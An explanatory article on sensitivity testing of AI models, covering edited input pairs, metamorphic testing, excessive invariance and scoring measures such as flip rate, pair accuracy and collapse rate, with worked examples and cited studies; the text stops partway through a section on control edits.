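# Sensitivity testing of AI models: does the answer change when the input changes in a way that should change it?

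## What does a sensitivity test check?

In a sensitivity test, the tester asks an AI model a question about an image, a recording or a text, edits that input so that the correct answer changes, and asks the same question again to see whether the model's answer changes too. Much of this work concerns vision-language models and audio-language models, which are language models that also receive images or sound, converted into a form they can process.

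A model might be shown a photograph of three cups on a table and asked, "How many cups are on the table?" The gold answer, which the test's makers have established as correct, is three. An editor then adds a fourth cup and leaves the rest of the photograph alone. The question stays the same, but its gold answer is now four. The two photographs form an edited pair, and adding the cup is a meaning-altering edit, a change to the input that changes the correct answer to the same question.

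If the editor had only changed the tablecloth from white to blue, the gold answer would still be three. That would be a meaning-preserving edit, since the correct answer is the same and a viewer can still work it out. An invariance test makes such edits and checks that the model's answer doesn't change.

### The four outcomes

Each edit either changes the gold answer or does not, and the model's answer either changes or does not.

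| | The model's answer stays | The model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| The gold answer stays (blue tablecloth) | Correct stability: "three", then "three" | Spurious change: "three", then "four" |
| The gold answer changes (fourth cup) | Failure to update: "three", then "three" | Correct update: "three", then "four" |

Invariance tests cover the upper row and sensitivity tests the lower one. The cell names apply only if the model answered correctly for the original photograph. A model that answers "five" to every picture also gives the same answer when the tablecloth is blue, but that stability doesn't make the model correct.

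Very small edits can cause spurious changes. *perturber* (2026), which describes a software library for making harmless edits to text, gives examples in which a doubled space or a typo flips a language model's answer, even though a separate model had judged each pair of texts to mean the same thing. These are a few selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows a failure to update. It used 197 image pairs in which an edit changed a familiar count, such as the number of an animal's legs. A small model, Qwen-3B, answered 138 of the original images correctly but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 cases, it kept its original answer. Legs are a hard case because the usual number is so well known, whereas there is a much weaker expectation about the number of cups on a table.

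A test can also edit the text and keep the image fixed. In *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, Lee (2025) edited photograph captions and measured how nine models scored the match between caption and image. A good score should hold steady when the caption is paraphrased and drop when the caption names the wrong object, colour or number. EVA02-CLIP ranked the original caption above the altered one in about 90% of comparisons. One of the SigLIP models did so in 47%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance, and its scores also changed more under paraphrase. A model can therefore do badly on both kinds of edit, and outputs that change easily are not evidence that it responds to meaning.

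Which row an edit belongs to depends on the question as well as the edit. *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (2026) lists blur, noise, colour filters and horizontal flipping among its mild, meaning-preserving transformations. Flipping the photograph of the cups still leaves three cups, but it changes the answer to "Which cup is furthest left?" A blue tint doesn't affect the count, but it may affect the answer to a question about colour. *InstMoE* (2026) changed the pitch and speed of spoken recordings and added noise, without changing the words, and counted it as a gain when a model's judgement of the speaker's sentiment stayed the same. The answer to "What did she say?" clearly should stay the same after these edits, but it is less certain that the sentiment should, since pitch conveys some of a speaker's feeling.

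Test makers therefore have to verify their edits. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) explains that if an edit damages what is being tested, a changed output may be a proper response to the damage. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a text edit as meaning-preserving only if it leaves the gold answer unchanged and removes nothing a reader needs to reach it. They had a language model judge samples of every type of edit, and three human annotators label samples of the riskiest types; 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

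### Two other meanings of "sensitivity"

Language model researchers also use "sensitivity" for a fault. Prompt sensitivity usually means that answers change when someone rewords or reformats a question without changing its meaning, which is the spurious-change cell of the table. Romanou and colleagues measured it on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most damaging word-level edits, such as typos and stray spaces, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.49 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.32 points for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases lowered Claude's accuracy by only 0.38 points.

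*PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly. It tests 22 vision-language models on 11 ways of varying a prompt. Some variations, such as rewording the question or blurring the image, keep the correct answer the same. Others, such as inserting "not" into the question or swapping two pictures, change it. *PARC* includes both kinds in prompt sensitivity, so a model it rates as highly "sensitive" to negation handles negation badly. In a sensitivity test, by contrast, a model passes if it responds to the change as it should.

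In medicine and statistics, sensitivity is the true-positive rate, such as the share of people with a disease whom a test flags. A model can have a true-positive rate of 100% and still fail every sensitivity test. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Are there more than three cups?" for both photographs in every pair. It flags all the four-cup photographs, but it fails the sensitivity tests because its answer never changes.

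### How an image or a sound reaches a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented as a list of numbers called a vector. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and it builds an answer one token at a time. A photograph also has to enter the model as vectors.

In the common design, a second neural network, the vision encoder, cuts the picture into small square patches. A picture of 336 × 336 pixels, cut into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The encoder computes a vector for each patch that reflects what the patch and its surroundings show, and a small connecting network turns these vectors into visual tokens in the format of the language model's own tokens. The language model receives the visual tokens and the tokens of the question in one sequence and computes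 its answer from all of them.

Models process sound in a similar way. An audio encoder usually starts from a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy a recording has at each frequency in each fraction of a second, and converts stretches of it into audio tokens. Designs vary, and some models have no separate encoder, but in the last step a language model nearly always predicts text from a sequence that comes only partly from the image or recording.

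The language model can answer a question about an image without the image. In the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models that *Lost in Read-out* (2026) examines, a text-only question never passes through the vision encoder, and the language model still produces an answer. Training on large amounts of text teaches it which words are likely to follow others. After "How many legs does this dog have?" the most likely continuation is "four", whatever the photograph shows. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) withheld the image from four models and offered "unknown" as an answer option. All four chose it at a rate of 0.00.

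The language prior is the answer that a model would favour from the words of the question and general knowledge alone. This answer is often correct, since most dogs do have four legs, so a model that relies on it can get many questions right on a test meant to measure vision.

A shortcut is any rule that usually gives the right answer by relying on something that merely accompanies it. Following the language prior is one shortcut, but others use the image. Suppose each of the three cups stands on a saucer and the model in effect counts saucers. Its answer, "three", is right and depends on the photograph, but not on the cups. If someone adds a fourth cup without a saucer, the model will still answer "three".

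An answer is grounded if it depends on the evidence in the input that makes it correct, which here is the cups. Otherwise it is ungrounded, whether or not it is correct. If the model answers "three" because it counted the saucers, the answer is ungrounded even though the model used the picture. A "three" that comes from the language prior is also ungrounded. On the original photograph, both look the same as a grounded "three", and a sensitivity test is an attempt to tell them apart.

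### The ancestor in software testing

Software engineers were checking programs with pairs of related inputs long before vision-language models existed. They did so because of the oracle problem, the difficulty of finding a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, calls such a procedure a test oracle. A list of gold answers can serve as one, but for many programs nobody has such a list. To confirm that a route is the shortest through a large network, for instance, a tester might have to compare it with every other route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the network.

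Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed running the program again on a new input derived from the old one and checking the new output against what the first run implies. The standard illustration, which Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, also use, is a program that computes the sine function. Suppose it returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people can tell by looking whether that is right. But for every x,

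sin(π − x) = sin x,

so the program must return the same value, rounding aside, for π − 12. If it does not, it contains a fault, and the tester has found this out without knowing the true value of either sine. Testers call 12 the source input, π − 12 the follow-up input, and the rule that connects the inputs and their outputs a metamorphic relation.

The rule sin(π − x) = sin x requires the output to stay the same, so checking it is an invariance test. Other relations require the output to change. Because sin(−x) = −sin x, a program that returns −0.5365 for 12 must return +0.5365 for −12. A broken program that returned 0.5 for every input would satisfy the first rule but fail the second, and one that returned 0 for every input would satisfy both. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) explain in their review of the field, *Metamorphic Testing*, that metamorphic relations are necessary conditions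 of correctness, but even a large set of them may not be sufficient. But they also cite an experiment on six programs in which three to six varied relations per program, on average, exposed at least 90% of the faults that a full oracle could detect.

Some metamorphic tests of language models check only that the answer stays the same when the input is reworded without changing its meaning. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026), for example, requires every rewritten text to keep the original's meaning and treats a changed prediction as a sign that the model is brittle or relies on a shortcut. Sensitivity tests check that the answer changes when the input changes in a way that should change it.

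### A different answer or the right one

After an edit that changes the input's meaning, a test can require only that the model's answer change (the weak requirement) or that the new answer be correct (the strong requirement). If the edit adds a fourth cup to a scene with three, a model that changes its count from "three" to "five" meets the weak requirement but fails the strong one.

The 1998 report by Chen and colleagues includes a small program whose output changes when it should, but to the wrong value. The program searches a sorted list for a number and should return the number's position, or −1 if the number is absent. The list is 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. When the tester searches for 25, the program correctly returns 6. The tester then searches for the neighbours, 18 and 40, whose positions must be 5 and 7. The program returns −1 for both, because an error in one line makes it skip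 an entry each time it moves to the upper half of the list. A tester who checked only whether the output changed would have passed the program.

The two requirements are sometimes equivalent. Schmalfuss and colleagues score a pair of prompts with different meanings as consistent if the two answers differ. Many of their questions compare two pictures and allow only "Left" or "Right", so a model that was right before the edit and then changes its answer must be right after it. Similarly, when "Which object is red?" becomes "Which object is not red?", every option except the original answer is correct. But a model that answers wrongly both times, "Left" for "Right" and then "Right" for "Left", also meets the weak requirement that its answer change. When the answer is a count, even a model that was right before the edit can meet the weak requirement and be wrong afterward, because there are many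 wrong numbers it could give.

A metamorphic relation allows something in between, for testers who have no gold answers. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, edit the data behind a chart, redraw it, and work out how the edit must transform the correct answer. If they multiply a series of values by some number, the value that a model reads off must grow by the same factor. If they delete the tallest bar, the answer to "Which is largest?" must become the runner-up. In symbols, an edit g comes with a known function φ that turns the old correct answer into the new one, and the model passes if

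(answer after the edit) = φ(answer before the edit).

When the edit adds a fourth cup, φ adds one. Because the check uses the model's own first answer instead of the gold answer, it can miss errors that affect both photographs alike. A model that always counts one cup too many answers "four" and then "five", so it passes. Doubling the number of cups reveals the error, because the model answers "seven" for six cups, and twice its first answer is eight. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that an edit that adds and an edit that multiplies together catch every error of the form "multiply the true value by α and add β", as long as the model makes the same error on both versions, and that neither edit is enough alone. When they sorted 200 wrong chart readings from three models by hand, 151 had this form and the other 49 were mix-ups of labels. A tester with gold answers can catch the over-counting model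 without a second edit, because "four" is already wrong for a photograph of three cups.

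## Why should a reliable model's answer change when the meaning of its input changes?

Someone who shows a model a photograph of a table and asks how many cups are on it wants an answer about that table. A reliable model answers correctly across the photographs it is likely to receive, including ones that differ only in the number of cups. Its answer should therefore change when the number of cups changes, and sensitivity tests check whether it does.

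### The argument

1. For a given question, the input determines the gold answer. Write o(x) for the gold answer to input x and f(x) for the model's answer. The model is right about x when f(x) = o(x).
2. A meaning-altering edit turns x into a new input x′ with a different gold answer, so o(x′) ≠ o(x).
3. If the model repeats itself, so that f(x′) = f(x), its one answer can match at most one of the two gold answers. The model is therefore wrong about x, about x′ or about both.
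4. An invariance test checks that f(x′) = f(x) after an edit that leaves the gold answer alone. A model that has one fixed answer to each question, whatever the input, passes every such test.
5. A model's stability therefore counts as reliability only if its answer also changes when the gold answer does.

The third premise limits the score of a model that gives the same answer to both photographs in every edited pair. With n pairs, there are 2n photographs, and the model can be right about at most one per pair, so its accuracy per photograph is at most n/2n = 50%. It never gets both right, so its pair accuracy is 0/n = 0. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) draws the same contrast for yes/no questions, where always guessing the most common answer succeeds about half the time on single scenes but never on complementary pairs.

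The first two premises can fail in practice. For example, "several" is a fair answer for both three cups and four, so a model could give that answer both times and be right. Test makers therefore have to choose questions whose two gold answers exclude each other, and check that they do.

Passing a sensitivity test is necessary for reliability but not sufficient, as with the relations in metamorphic testing. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) explains that nobody can label every input close to a given original, so some edits always go untried.

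A model can give stable results when the wording changes and still miss changes in meaning. Lee found that paraphrasing a caption changed the matching score of CLIP ViT-B/16, an older image-text model, by only 0.008 on average. Putting a wrong number into the caption lowered the score by 0.004 on average. The model preferred the true caption to the one with the wrong number in 66.5% of comparisons, against 95.5% when the edit named the wrong object. A tester who tried only paraphrases would have rated this model highly and missed its weakness with counts.

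Some current work still uses stability as its main evidence. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight language models identify the morally relevant features of 1,000 short scenarios, then added distractions such as irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. The number of features changed, but their meaning stayed much the same, which they take as evidence that the models pick out the right features. However, a model that listed harm, fairness and honesty for every scenario would also be completely stable. To rule this out, Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with human judgement, which they take to show that models do well on scenarios without distractions. Their conclusion therefore depends on the strength of those comparisons. A sensitivity test could provide further evidence by changing one relevant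 fact, such as whether a patient gave consent, and checking whether the list of features changes.

### Early tests with pairs of images

The models in the following history are long out of date, but later tests still use the designs.

The problem appeared early in visual question answering, the task of answering questions about pictures. The question writers for the 2015 VQA dataset could see the pictures as they wrote, so they asked "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" about pictures that had one. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) calculated that a model could answer "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest of the question or looking at the picture, and score 87% on those questions.

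*Yin and Yang* (2015) had already tackled this for yes/no questions about clip-art scenes. Its dataset pairs nearly every question with two similar scenes, one where the answer is "yes" and one where it is "no". Clip art is easy to rearrange, but Goyal and colleagues considered such fine editing impossible for photographs, so they searched for suitable ones. They showed a worker the question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original. The worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph, and their most common answer became the gold answer. In about 9% of cases, this matched the original answer, so the second premise failed for those pairs.

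HieCoAtt, a leading model trained on the original, unbalanced data, answered correctly for both photographs in 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer for both in 59.9%. Its answer changed in the other 40.1%, so at most about a third of the changes were from one correct answer to the other. When Goyal and colleagues trained the same model on balanced data, it got 17.7% of pairs right and gave the same answer for both photographs in 49.4%. Training on balanced pairs helped, but the model still failed on most test pairs.

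### The same idea in text

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones and vice versa. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make only the changes needed to reverse its sentiment. Counterfactually augmented data is training data that includes such rewritten examples alongside the originals.

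After training on 1,707 original reviews, a Bi-LSTM, a small neural network of a type common at the time, classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones, where guessing would give about 50%. The accuracy of BERT, a larger model that had already been trained on a large amount of text, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. Simple word-counting models revealed one cause of such drops. They had learned to treat "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. The workers had no reason to change a film's genre, so these words stayed when the verdict changed. After training on both original and rewritten reviews, the Bi-LSTM classified 92.0% of the rewritten ones correctly.

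Gardner and colleagues turned the idea into a general testing method. A contrast set is a small group of inputs made by editing one test example, usually so that the gold answer changes. Experts on each dataset write the edits without looking at any model's answers, so the set doesn't target the quirks of one model. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model answers the original and all its edits correctly.

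One of the ten was NLVR2, in which a model judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true. The experts changed a word in the sentence or replaced a photograph. A model called LXMERT scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited examples. Its consistency, the share of sets it got entirely right, was 30.1%. This figure looks worse than it is because a set contained the original and about two edited examples, so a model with these accuracies and unrelated errors would get roughly 0.764 × 0.611 × 0.611 ≈ 29% of sets entirely right. The fall from 76.4% to 61.1% is better evidence of a weakness.

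A lower score could also mean that the edited examples are harder. Gardner et al. checked this on four of the other datasets by answering examples written by their colleagues. The researchers' own scores fell by 0.4 points on film reviews and by at most 6.8 points on any of the four, while the models they tested lost 4.6 to 15.2 points on the same datasets.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought metamorphic testing to language models with CheckList, a method and software tool that includes both invariance tests and "directional expectation" tests. They tested models that decide whether two questions ask the same thing. Replacing a person's name with the same new name in both questions should not change the answer, but BERT failed on 11.8% of such cases. When the name is replaced in only one question, the questions are about different people and can't be duplicates.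 BERT failed on 35.1% of those cases and a related model, RoBERTa, on 30.1%, though both scored about 91% on the ordinary test.

Not every directional test is a sensitivity test. CheckList also adds phrases such as "You are lame." to messages sent to airlines and requires only that the sentiment score not rise by more than 0.1, so a model that gives every message the same score passes.

### Too much stability

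Research on image classifiers reached the same idea later. It had concentrated on adversarial examples in which a tiny change to an image, often invisible to people, makes a classifier change its answer even though the right answer is the same. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) described the reverse fault, called excessive invariance, in which the classifier's output stays the same even though the image has changed enough to change the right answer.

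Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that can run backwards, from its output to an image. The output contains 1,000 values that determine which kind of object the network identifies, and many more that don't affect the answer. They combined the 1,000 determining values from one image with the remaining values from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 kinds of object as the first. The network's error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a widely used network.

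Training a classifier to ignore small changes can make this fault worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) first reported this, and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gave the full argument. A common defence against adversarial examples trains the model to give the same answer for every input within some distance ε of a training image, usually measured by how much the pixels change. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different gold answer, and suppose the model answers x correctly.

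- Some input x₂ lies at distance ε*(x) from x and has a different gold answer, so o(x₂) ≠ o(x).
- Suppose the defence succeeds with an ε larger than ε*(x). Then x₂ lies inside the region where the model's answer is constant, so f(x₂) = f(x).
- Since f(x) = o(x), the model's answer for x₂ is o(x), which is wrong.

Choosing a smaller ε avoids this error but permits another, because distance in pixels is a poor measure of change in meaning. Dimming the lights in the photograph of the cups changes nearly every pixel but leaves the count at three, while adding a small fourth cup in the background changes the count but only a few pixels. An ε small enough to exclude the photograph with the fourth cup may also exclude the dimmed one, and the model is then allowed to change its count when the lights are dimmed.

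A better distance measure would solve the problem if it always placed inputs with the same gold answer closer together than inputs with different gold answers. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the original task, because anyone who had one could label a new input correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They used an existing model that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test images, as long as no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They edited 100 digits within this limit, using an automated method to try to turn one digit into another, and asked people what they saw. The model's answer matched the original label in 96% of cases but matched people's judgement in only 63%. On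 50 digits that one of the researchers edited by hand, it matched people's judgement 12% of the time. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it covered changes that turned one digit into another.

When automated edits changed people's judgement, an ordinary classifier agreed with people in 51% of cases, while Binary-ABS, a classifier designed to resist small changes, agreed in 8%.

The trade-off applies to stability defined by a fixed distance. Stability and sensitivity need not always conflict, since a model that is right about every input has both. Tramèr and colleagues lessened the problem by also training on slightly rotated and shifted digits, though the models they trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended one. EVA02-CLIP usually preferred the true caption in Lee's comparison, and its scores also changed the least under paraphrase.

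### Why stability is easier to test

Metamorphic testing requires the answer after an edit to equal φ applied to the answer before it. In mathematics, this property is called equivariance. Invariance is the special case in which φ leaves the answer unchanged. It is much easier to test, because a program can add typos to almost any text and rely on the gold answer staying the same. To test other cases of equivariance, the program has to change the text's meaning and also know the new gold answer.

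Gardner and colleagues found it very hard to write general rules for edits that change an input's meaning, because a program that made these edits would usually need to be able to do the task being tested. They recommend that people write the edits instead. This took one to three minutes per example on most of their datasets, but about 15 minutes for sentence parsing.

Testing stability takes less work than testing sensitivity, which may help explain why large evaluations favour it. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 language models on a wide range of tasks. Its robustness score is a model's worst-case accuracy over a set of changes such as typos. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, a model called TNLG v2 fell from 72.6% to 38.9% accuracy under these changes. Because the score counts correct answers, a model can't do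 well just by giving the same answer each time. But adding typos doesn't test whether the model would change its answer if the plot changed.

### Objections to the argument

Even without edited pairs, a large and varied test set can expose a model that ignores the picture if the same question appears about equally often with tables that have three cups and tables that have four. Such a model would get many of the answers wrong. Goyal and colleagues stress that the balance has to hold within each question. A dataset could have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers overall and still reward guessing if "yes" were nearly always right for one question and "no" for another. In the original VQA data, the answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time.

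A larger dataset doesn't correct this by itself. The original VQA dataset had 614,000 questions, yet the top four entries in its 2016 competition were within 0.15 points of one another on yes/no questions. Goyal and colleagues attribute the near-tie to language priors, which let very different models get similar scores. Gardner and colleagues say that collecting more data in the same way reproduces the same biases.

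In an extreme case, Jacobsen and colleagues added one pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, in a position that gave the digit away. A standard network made no errors on its training images. When they removed the pixel, its error rate rose to 73.8%, although every digit was still legible. A test of any size would have missed this fault if every picture in it carried the pixel. Pairs also have an advantage over a large balanced test because the two photographs differ in one known respect. If the model gives the same answer to both, the tester knows which change it failed to follow.

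Relying on base rates, the frequencies of different answers, can be rational, but a rational guesser also takes account of the picture. Suppose "yes" is correct for 98% of questions about whether a picture shows a clock. Before seeing the picture, the odds of "yes" are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing it are those odds multiplied by how much more likely the picture is if the answer is "yes" than if it is "no". If a sharp photograph of a bare wall is 1,000 times more likely when there is no clock, the odds become 49 to 1,000. The probability of "yes" is then below 5%, so a rational guesser switches to "no". If the photograph is so blurred that it is only five times more likely when there is no clock, the odds are 49 to 5 and "yes" is still the better answer, at about 91%. Keeping the same answer can therefore be rational when an edit is hard to see, which is a good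 reason to check that people can answer the edited version.

Kaushik and colleagues point out that ordinary statistical learning treats any pattern that predicts the answer as useful, with no separate category for coincidental patterns. If gulls usually appear on beaches, a beach is evidence of a gull. Their test is causal, and it counts a pattern as spurious if changing that factor would not change the correct label. A gull moved to a car park is still a gull, so the link between beaches and gulls is spurious. A model that relies on beaches may still be useful where gulls and beaches keep occurring together, but its accuracy there doesn't show how accurate it will be in a car park.

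Some questions don't depend on the image. "What is the capital of France?" has the same gold answer however the photograph is edited, so the argument's second premise never applies and a model's answer shouldn't change. But a question can depend on the image even if its answer is nearly always the same. The workers in Goyal and colleagues' project couldn't find a suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions. "What color is the banana?" was a typical case, because the available bananas were yellow, but an editor could make the missing pair by painting the banana blue. In other cases, the object in question was so small that none of the 24 similar photographs contained it. The 22% therefore reflects what the workers could find, and many of those questions may still depend on the image.

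## How is a response to an edit scored, and what must it be compared with?

For each pair of an original input and its edited version, the tester compares the model's two answers with two gold answers. The tester can score these comparisons in several ways, and the same answers can score well by one method and poorly by another.

Let xᵢ be the original input in pair i and xᵢ′ its edited version, with n pairs. As before, f(x) is the model's answer to input x and o(x) is the gold answer. For every pair, o(xᵢ′) ≠ o(xᵢ).

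- Flip rate = (number of pairs with f(xᵢ′) ≠ f(xᵢ)) / n
- Accuracy on the edited version = (number of pairs with f(xᵢ′) = o(xᵢ′)) / n
- Pair accuracy = (number of pairs with f(xᵢ) = o(xᵢ) and f(xᵢ′) = o(xᵢ′)) / n
- Collapse rate = (number of pairs with at least one correct answer and f(xᵢ′) = f(xᵢ)) / (number of pairs with at least one correct answer)

The collapse rate comes from *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of 687 edited image pairs. Their definition also requires the repeated answer to be non-empty, which is already true if the answer matches one of the two gold answers.

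Suppose a model answers questions about 100 edited pairs of photographs as follows.

| The model's two answers | Pairs | Correct answers | Did the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 80 | Yes |
| One right, same answer twice | 20 | 20 | No |
| One right, two different answers | 25 | 25 | Yes |
| Both wrong, same answer twice | 5 | 0 | No |
| Both wrong, two different answers | 10 | 0 | Yes |

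The model gives 125 correct answers to 200 photographs, so its accuracy per photograph is 62.5%. Its pair accuracy is 40/100 = 40%, and its flip rate is (40 + 25 + 10)/100 = 75%. At least one answer is right in 40 + 20 + 25 = 85 pairs, and the model gives the same answer to both photographs in 20 of them, so its collapse rate is 20/85, or about 23.5%.

The table isn't enough to calculate accuracy on the edited photographs, because it doesn't show which photograph the model got right in the 45 pairs with one correct answer. If the model got the original right in 30 of them, its accuracy is 70% on the originals and 55% on the edited versions.

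### What each score hides

Accuracy per photograph hides how the correct answers fall into pairs. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general relation:

accuracy per item = pair accuracy + ½ × (share of pairs with exactly one correct answer).

Here that is 40% + ½ × 45% = 62.5%. A model with the same score could have a pair accuracy as low as 25%, if it got exactly one photograph right in each remaining pair, or as high as 62.5%, if it got both wrong in each remaining pair.

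Comparing accuracy before and after an edit can also hide changes, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. In the tests that accompany *perturber*, one kind of harmless text edit that swaps in easily confused words left every model's accuracy almost unchanged, yet around fifty of each model's answers changed.

The flip rate doesn't show whether the new answer is right. The model in the example changed its answer in 75 pairs but answered both versions correctly in only 40 of them. Counting only changes in the expected direction partly fixes this. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) does this with a "Predicted Flip Rate", for edits such as removing a cost from a scenario or raising its severity.

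Pair accuracy doesn't show why a model failed. In 20 of the 60 pairs that the model failed, it answered the original correctly and gave the same answer after the edit, which suggests that it missed the change. In 15 others, it was wrong both times and may have been unable to do the task.

The collapse rate is meant to isolate failures to update in pairs where the model shows some ability. Restricting it to those pairs matters most for weak models. Suppose a model is tested on 100 pairs. In 90 of them, it gives two different wrong answers. In five, it answers both versions correctly. In the other five, it gives the same answer to both versions, and that answer is correct for only one of them. The model repeats its answer in only 5% of all pairs, which looks excellent, but its collapse rate is 5/10, or 50%, because the 90 pairs it got entirely wrong are excluded.

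But the collapse rate ignores pairs where both answers are wrong, and it doesn't count a change from a correct "three" to an incorrect "five" as collapse. Zhu and colleagues therefore warn that a low collapse rate on counting questions doesn't mean counting is easy, since many models solve few of those pairs. They report the collapse rate alongside pair accuracy. It adds less for yes/no questions, because a model that gets exactly one answer in a pair right must have given the same answer twice.

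Random guessing also gives a different value on each score. If a model picks one of k options at random for each photograph, it gets both right with probability 1/k². *Test-Time Matching* (2025) proves a more general version of this result for groups of images and captions. The guesser changes its answer with probability 1 − 1/k, and its expected collapse rate is 2/(2k − 1). The comparison below uses four options.

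| Score | Model in the example | Random guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per photograph | 62.5% | 25% |
| Pair accuracy | 40% | 6.25% |
| Flip rate | 75% | 75% |
| Collapse rate | 23.5% | 28.6% |

Flip rate alone does not distinguish the model from the guesser, and their collapse rates are also close. They differ on the two scores that require correct answers.

### Why a flip rate needs a control edit

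Even a model that isn't guessing may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in text. They took 919 vignettes (short patient descriptions) from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and left out any case where gender mattered to the diagnosis. They then swapped all the gender terms, such as "he" for "she" and "male" for "female", and asked for the diagnosis again.

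When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in a set of vignettes, an 8-billion-parameter version of the DeepSeek-R1 model changed its answer for 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference, about seven vignettes, was not statistically significant. A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. That difference was statistically significant, but it is much smaller than the 7.4% that a tester without a control edit would have reported as gender bias.

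An edit never changes only one thing. Replacing "he" with "she" changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the tokens that the model receives and how often those tokens appear together in ordinary text. In causal inference, the study of cause and effect, this is called a compound treatment, an intervention that combines the factor of interest with other changes. Adding a fourth cup to a photograph is also a compound treatment, because the edit adds a shadow and covers part of the tablecloth.

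To check that an effect isn't due to wording, one can make the same change in several ways and see whether the effect holds in each. Yang and colleagues instead use a control edit to estimate how much wording alone changes the model's answers.

### Choosing a fair control

A control edit should be about as large as the edit it is compared with, because the amount of rewording can itself affect the answers. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 vignettes more and more heavily and asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each patient could manage at home. The model changed 6% of its answers when the paraphrase changed 5% of the tokens, and 14% when it changed 60% of them. With a control of the wrong size, a one-word gender swap could look harmless or a complete rewrite could look harmful.

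They therefore asked another language model, GPT-5.2, to paraphrase each text, up to 50 times, until the share of changed tokens was within half a percentage point of the target. This worked for 98% of the gender edits. For edits that rewrote much of the text, most paraphrases fell short of the target, so those controls were too mild. A control that is too mild makes the edit under test look more influential than it is.

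Yang and colleagues used these controls to revisit MedPerturb, a dataset whose makers had reported that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. The reanalysis covered 100 vignettes, three yes/no questions about treatment and two Llama models. The four kinds of edit were swapping gender terms, removing them, adding expressions of uncertainty such as "maybe", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. With five measures of change, this made 120 tests.

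When a study runs 120 tests, a few will probably look significant by chance, so Yang and colleagues set a stricter threshold for each one. Only five tests met it. All five concerned colourful language and the smaller model, and none concerned gender.

The choice of control affected this result. When the control was a fixed, irrelevant sentence ("A family member came with me to the appointment."), the uncertain and colourful edits passed many more of the tests. But these edits changed far more text than the added sentence did, so the comparison was unfair to the model. The gender edits did not stand out even against this milder control.

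Asking exactly the same question again is an even milder control. It measures random variation, since most models generate text partly at random. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), reordering the options of multiple-choice questions changed the answers of closed models, whose weights aren't public, about as often as repeating the questions with the options in the same order. Without the repeat, a tester would have attributed the changes to the reordering.

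Comparing an edit only with repeats of the original question isn't always enough. In the MedPerturb reanalysis, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed more change than repetition alone, but 12 of those 14 showed no detectable difference from paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the drop from 14 to 2 may come from differences between the two statistical tests.

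### Comparing the edit with its control

The comparison is fairest within each input, because some questions are much easier to disturb than others. For each original text pᵢ, let pᵢ′ be the version with the edit under test and pᵢ″ the version with the control edit. If d measures how much the model's output changes, the tester calculates

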